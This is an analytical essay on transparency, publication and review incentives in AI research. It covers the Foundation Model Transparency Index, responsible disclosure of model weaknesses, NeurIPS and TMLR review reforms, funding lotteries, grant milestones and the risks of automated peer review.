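Researchers at Stanford have scored major AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and what happens after people start using a model. Researchers need the details about training to compare how efficient models are, and the details about use to measure how models benefit people.

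The 18-point fall may overstate how much companies' disclosure declined from the year before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. It scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. If those four averaged 20 and the other nine averaged 49, the overall average would be 40, even though the nine had dropped only nine points from 58. Stricter scoring could explain part of that drop too.

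Individual companies are easier to compare over time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. New entrants can't explain that drop, though changes in the indicators may explain some of it. To measure the rest, the team could score the 2024 disclosures by the 2025 rules, or the reverse. Stanford HAI also concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and that the industry as a whole has no strong incentive to disclose or conceal.

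### When publishing helps and when it does harm

Outsiders can find mistakes that a company's own staff have missed or would prefer not to mention. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson give the example of Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, who documented racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition systems in 2018. They needed only the systems' outputs to do this, but researchers would need much more access to find out why a model behaves badly.

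Companies may also want to stop their own researchers from publishing criticism. Klinger and colleagues say Google's opposition to a paper on the ethical risks of large language models eventually led it to dismiss Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of its leading ethics researchers. The paper was still published in 2021. Klinger and colleagues infer that companies have strong incentives to play down the weaknesses of deep learning. One dispute can't show how often such incentives affect what companies publish, and the most useful evidence would be papers that were never published.

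Openness also helps slow research survive. If a company cancels a project after three years and keeps the results private, another group has to repeat the work before building on it. Publishing the methods, code and failures lets others take up the idea even decades later, as happened with neural networks. This especially helps exploratory work, because the people who find a use for it may be in another field and wouldn't know to ask for it.

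A small group that publishes early can lose credit for its idea. Suppose two people have spent four years on an approach and need one more year to make it work. A company with a hundred engineers reads their preprint and finishes the work in two months. The field gets its result sooner, but the next pair of researchers may decide that four years of work isn't worth the risk. Letting people keep unfinished work private for a while can therefore lead to more openness in the end, if they publish once they finish or give up.

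Researchers may also withhold a finding because publishing it could endanger the public. If a researcher discovers a string of text that makes many models answer harmful requests, developers need to know about it, but publishing it would also help anyone who wants to misuse the models. A sensible compromise is to tell developers first and publish after they have had time to respond. This works for models that companies run on their own computers, but not for copies that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't force them to install a fix. Releasing a model's weights therefore requires more caution than publishing a paper, which can often describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it.

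Safety research that might also speed up capability is harder to judge. Work meant to explain models can also help people build new ones, as it did with the Mamba architecture. Suppose a group expects adequate safety methods in ten years and dangerous systems in twelve, a margin of two years. Publishing a result would bring the safety methods forward to eight years and the dangerous systems to eleven, a margin of three. Keeping it private would help only the group's own work, so the safety methods would arrive in 9.5 years and the dangerous systems still in twelve, a margin of 2.5. The group should therefore publish. If publishing would instead move the dates to nine and ten years, the margin would shrink to one, and the group should keep the result private.

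The group can only guess at these dates, and it may be tempted to overestimate how dangerous its ideas are, because a dangerous idea is also an important one. Secrecy makes both the guess and the research harder to correct. Outside researchers might notice an error in a published result within weeks, while a small group that discusses the result only internally could build on it for years. Showing the work to a few trusted critics from other organisations would reduce this problem without making the result public. But those critics would probably know the group already and share many of its assumptions, and someone who could find another use for the idea might never hear of it.

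## Review and funding that reward other kinds of progress

A researcher with an unusual idea needs reviewers who will accept the first paper on it and funders who will pay for the years before it works. Lotfi and colleagues want both groups to keep using benchmarks but also reward other kinds of progress.

### Separate rankings for novelty and performance

Conference reviewers already consider several criteria, but the final decision often collapses them into one ranking. Lotfi and colleagues suggest running several rankings in parallel and accepting the top papers from each. Suppose a conference has room for two of these three invented papers, which reviewers have scored out of ten:

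| Paper | Novelty | Performance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the record holder and sets a new record | 3 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Combines two known methods and comes close to the record | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Introduces a new way of learning that scores badly so far | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |

The conference accepts the first two papers if it selects by average score. If it instead takes the top paper for performance and the top paper for novelty, it accepts the first and the third.

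The second paper loses its place despite having the best average, though many readers would get more use from its fairly new method, which works fairly well, than from either of the others. A conference could lose fewer such papers by reserving only a portion of its places, perhaps a tenth, for the top of the novelty ranking. It would also need a minimum standard of soundness, or a strange and badly tested idea could rank first.

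Lotfi and colleagues also want conferences to treat disagreement between reviewers as informative, since a paper that challenges common assumptions will probably divide reviewers. A paper with scores of 9, 9 and 3 has the same average as one with three 7s, but it may deserve a closer look. However, the 3 may come from the only reviewer who noticed a mistake in the proof, so somebody has to read the reasons for the scores.

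Lotfi and colleagues do not report testing parallel rankings. Novelty is also much harder to score than accuracy, and authors would have a reason to describe modest changes as radical.

### Contribution types

In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced a milder version of this idea. Authors submitting to its main track now choose one of five contribution types. Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper but interpret the criteria differently, according to NeurIPS's reviewing guidelines:

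| Type | How reviewers should judge it |
|---|---|
| General | By the usual criteria, such as whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier work or adds to understanding |
| Theory | Mainly by whether the proofs are correct, without penalising a lack of experiments |
| Use-Inspired | By whether it meets a real need outside the field, even if it uses unfamiliar datasets |
| Concept & Feasibility | By whether a highly novel idea has strong support, even if one paper can't validate all of it |
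| Negative Results | By whether a surprising failure changes how people understand an important question |

NeurIPS lists capsule networks, a 2017 neural network design, as an example of Concept & Feasibility. The researchers tested them on variants of the MNIST digits and didn't try to explore everything the design might do. A reviewer following the new guidelines wouldn't reject such a paper for lacking results on larger datasets.

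Papers of the last two types must meet a high standard for both significance and originality, which may limit what the change achieves. An author who expects a 25% chance of acceptance as General and 15% as Concept & Feasibility will choose General, and will probably add benchmark results to suit its reviewers. Nobody can change a paper's type after submission, so a wrong guess can lead to rejection. The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) is more flexible and lets reviewers judge a paper as a different type from the one its authors chose, provided the reviewers justify the change.

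The NeurIPS standard for negative results also excludes most failures. The result must contradict something that people widely believe, so reporting that an experiment went badly isn't enough. A paper like the 1994 analysis of why networks forget distant events fits this standard. But Karl and colleagues want to keep researchers from wasting effort on repeating failed experiments, including those whose failure would surprise nobody, and NeurIPS still doesn't accept reports of those.

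Other outlets have had mixed success with such work. Karl and colleagues mention an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning that has seen little recent activity, and a NeurIPS workshop on unexpected failures that was still running in 2023. They also cite an economic model in which researchers and society both benefit from publishing negative results, but only if competition isn't too fierce. Groups racing for the same record have a reason to withhold their failed experiments, because the results would help their rivals.

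NeurIPS will present the first papers accepted under these rules in December 2026, so nobody can know yet whether they will matter. NeurIPS could find out sooner whether the types change decisions by giving the same papers to two sets of reviewers and telling only one set which type the authors chose. The example papers can't show this because they predate the types by years.

In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the conference's programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, aim to discourage "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. If they succeed, someone who spends two years on a single paper will be at less of a disadvantage compared with someone who splits the same work into six.

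### Journals and position papers

Under the *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), reviewers ask whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in its findings. They don't have to decide whether the paper is among the best.

If the evidence is too weak for a claim, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. Suppose a paper tests a translation method only on English and German but claims it works for all languages. A conference reviewer might demand ten more languages. At TMLR the authors could instead limit the claim to English and German. This option removes much of the disadvantage that Diaz-Rodriguez describes for researchers who can't afford large experiments, without requiring anyone to accept weaker evidence.

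In 2024, TMLR accepted 69% of submissions, or 51% counting those that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track papers, or 24.52%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Different authors submit to each, so the gap doesn't measure how much easier it is to get the same paper into TMLR. TMLR also accepts papers year-round, which helps people whose work doesn't fit a conference deadline. Its median short paper took 97 days, compared with 126 at NeurIPS in 2024, though TMLR was six days slower than the year before and had trouble finding responsive reviewers.

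A journal that accepts more papers leaves readers and employers with more to sort through. TMLR therefore awards certifications to some papers after accepting them, and its editors compare one of these to being chosen for a talk at a leading conference. NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 journal papers for presentation this December, and 64 of them came from TMLR. A paper can be published without a record score, but it may still need to pass a more selective judgement before many people read it or a university counts it in hiring.

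Position-paper tracks accept arguments about what the field should do. Karl and colleagues, Diaz-Rodriguez, and Lotfi and colleagues all published their criticisms of benchmarks as position papers at ICML. But these tracks don't provide a place to publish a neglected method itself. Getting accepted can also be hard. In the first year of its position track, NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered, or about 8%.

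Lotfi and colleagues want venues for work whose goals are still unsettled, as in much of AI safety. The new Alignment Journal may become one. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its homepage lists papers under review, and people can volunteer to review a particular one. This could reach the few people interested in an obscure question, but volunteers may also be unusually sympathetic to the idea.

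### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, a funder pays for the clearly best applications, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots among the rest. Lotfi and colleagues propose something similar for papers. They argue that reviewers short of time give too much weight to what is easy to check, such as benchmark scores. Adding reviewers doesn't cancel this error if they all take the same shortcut.

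Suppose a funder can support ten of 20 about equally good applications, 15 for benchmark work and five for exploratory work. If reviewers break every tie in favour of the application more likely to produce a record score, all ten grants go to benchmark work. A lottery would give exploratory work 2.5 grants on average, with only a 1.6% chance of none. The funder is worst at deciding in advance which exploratory ideas are promising, and a lottery wouldn't require it to do so.

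A lottery also discards what reviewers know about the applications in the middle group. If their slight preferences usually identify the better project, drawing lots makes the results worse. The loss should be modest as long as the group contains only applications that are close in quality.

Some research funders already use modified lotteries. Lotfi and colleagues cite a paper on ranking and lottery at the Swiss National Science Foundation and a survey of whether applicants find a lottery acceptable. They don't report whether lotteries led to better research, and applicants could approve of a lottery because it is fair even if it selects weak proposals.

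A funder could find out fairly cheaply whether reviewers would have chosen better than a draw. Comparing the draw's winners and losers shows what the money achieved, because chance alone separates them, but it doesn't test the reviewers' judgment. For that, the reviewers could rank the middle group of proposals before the draw and keep the ranking secret. If, ten years later, the funded projects they ranked highest had done no better than those they ranked lowest, their preferences carried no useful information.

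### Time limits and interim milestones

Longer grants would let researchers work on questions they can't answer before the next deadline. But freeing researchers from benchmarks could also protect poor work. DARPA's generous early grants, whose managers couldn't judge the work they paid for, are some evidence of this risk.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that protected work must still excel by some standard, such as rigour, conceptual clarity or novelty. They would also give researchers a limited time and track the results afterwards. This answers the charge that nobody would be accountable, but it leaves the funder to choose the limit. Citations of the LSTM grew slowly for a decade, so a five-year limit based on citations might have ended work on it.

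Whether a limit helps depends on how many good ideas show promise before it. Suppose a funder can afford 100 five-year grants, and one idea in ten would succeed with ten years of support. If the funder commits to ten years each time, it can back 50 ideas and expect five successes. If it instead reviews every project after five years and renews the most promising fifth, it can start about 83 ideas, of which about eight would succeed if renewed. The funder gets about six successes if reviewers recognise three-quarters of those ideas, and about four if they recognise half. The two policies produce the same number of successes when reviewers recognise 60%.

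So the funder needs evidence of promise that doesn't depend on the idea already being useful. One possibility is a small test that could have contradicted the idea, like the signatures Diaz-Rodriguez recommends. Another is a series of increasingly difficult cases, like the tiny models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to explain. None of these models has any practical use, but an outsider can judge ARC's progress by the size of the largest one it can explain.

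Milestones can do harm if they are too close together. A funder who wanted a clear improvement every quarter might have stopped ARC's work on explaining the logic circuit at the NOT gates, a necessary step that barely improved the score. Researchers who set their own milestones can also choose easy ones, so somebody outside the project should agree to them beforehand. Researchers should be able to replace a milestone if they learn it was the wrong one, as long as they explain why.

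A prize, such as ARC's contest on estimating a network's behaviour, avoids these problems because the organiser judges only the result. But entrants have to pay for the work themselves until they win, so a prize suits people who already have a salary and computers, including researchers at companies willing to protect long-term work.

### Automated review

All these arrangements need careful reviewers, who are already scarce. AI tools let authors write papers faster, and overworked reviewers decide more randomly, which gives authors a reason to submit more weak papers. Using AI to review papers is a natural response. Hullman (2026) warns in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that the checks developers build into AI review tools will influence what researchers do.

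Hullman's argument depends on a distinction between two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering checks for basic signs that a paper is what it claims to be, such as whether the citations exist, the text isn't plagiarised and the code produces the reported numbers. These checks catch problems, but a paper that passes them may still be worthless. Epistemic filtering judges how valuable the science is from signs that a program can detect. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link such signs to research quality, and she found that researchers often slide from integrity filtering into epistemic filtering. Some proposals would use automated scores to choose which papers a person reads.

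Robustness is a popular sign that a result is reliable. A program reruns an analysis in every reasonable way and counts how often the result holds. But the versions aren't a random sample of anything, so a result that holds in 90% of them doesn't have a 90% chance of being true. If a model did well on ten benchmarks because its training data contained questions from all ten, the result would be consistent but wrong, and more computing wouldn't fix this. Hullman describes one proposal that would raise the number of checks in a typical economics paper from about 50 to about 7,000, without giving reviewers a theory for interpreting them.

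Researchers will also work towards whatever an automated reviewer rewards. If it gives credit for the number of variations of an experiment, a laboratory will run hundreds of them and spend less time asking whether its test measures the right ability, which is harder for a program to score. Leaderboards change behaviour in the same way, but one popular review tool could affect every subject at once. Automated review would probably disadvantage immature ideas most. Hullman's example is Copernicus's model of the solar system, which was simpler than the Earth-centred models but initially less accurate. An automated reviewer that prioritised accuracy would have recommended against it.

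Hullman wants developers of AI review tools to state what each check detects, what it is evidence for, on what assumptions, and how it should change a decision. She also wants them to say how reviewers might misread it and how authors might adapt. For example, a tool that finds missing code could prompt a request for the code without lowering the paper's score for importance. She doesn't want to ban AI from review, and she doesn't expect anyone to build a reviewer that authors can't game.

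Conferences have begun to experiment with AI in peer review. In a pilot for its 2026 conference, AAAI added an AI-generated review, without a rating or recommendation, to two human ones. People still make the decision, but Hullman argues that this isn't enough of a safeguard, because the flaws listed in the AI review still direct their attention. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes a more informative test, in which the conference randomly assigns reviewers to one of two policies on using language models and compares the outcomes. This should show whether AI assistance changes the scores, but not whether researchers will choose different projects once they know how AI will assess their papers, an effect that would take several years to appear.
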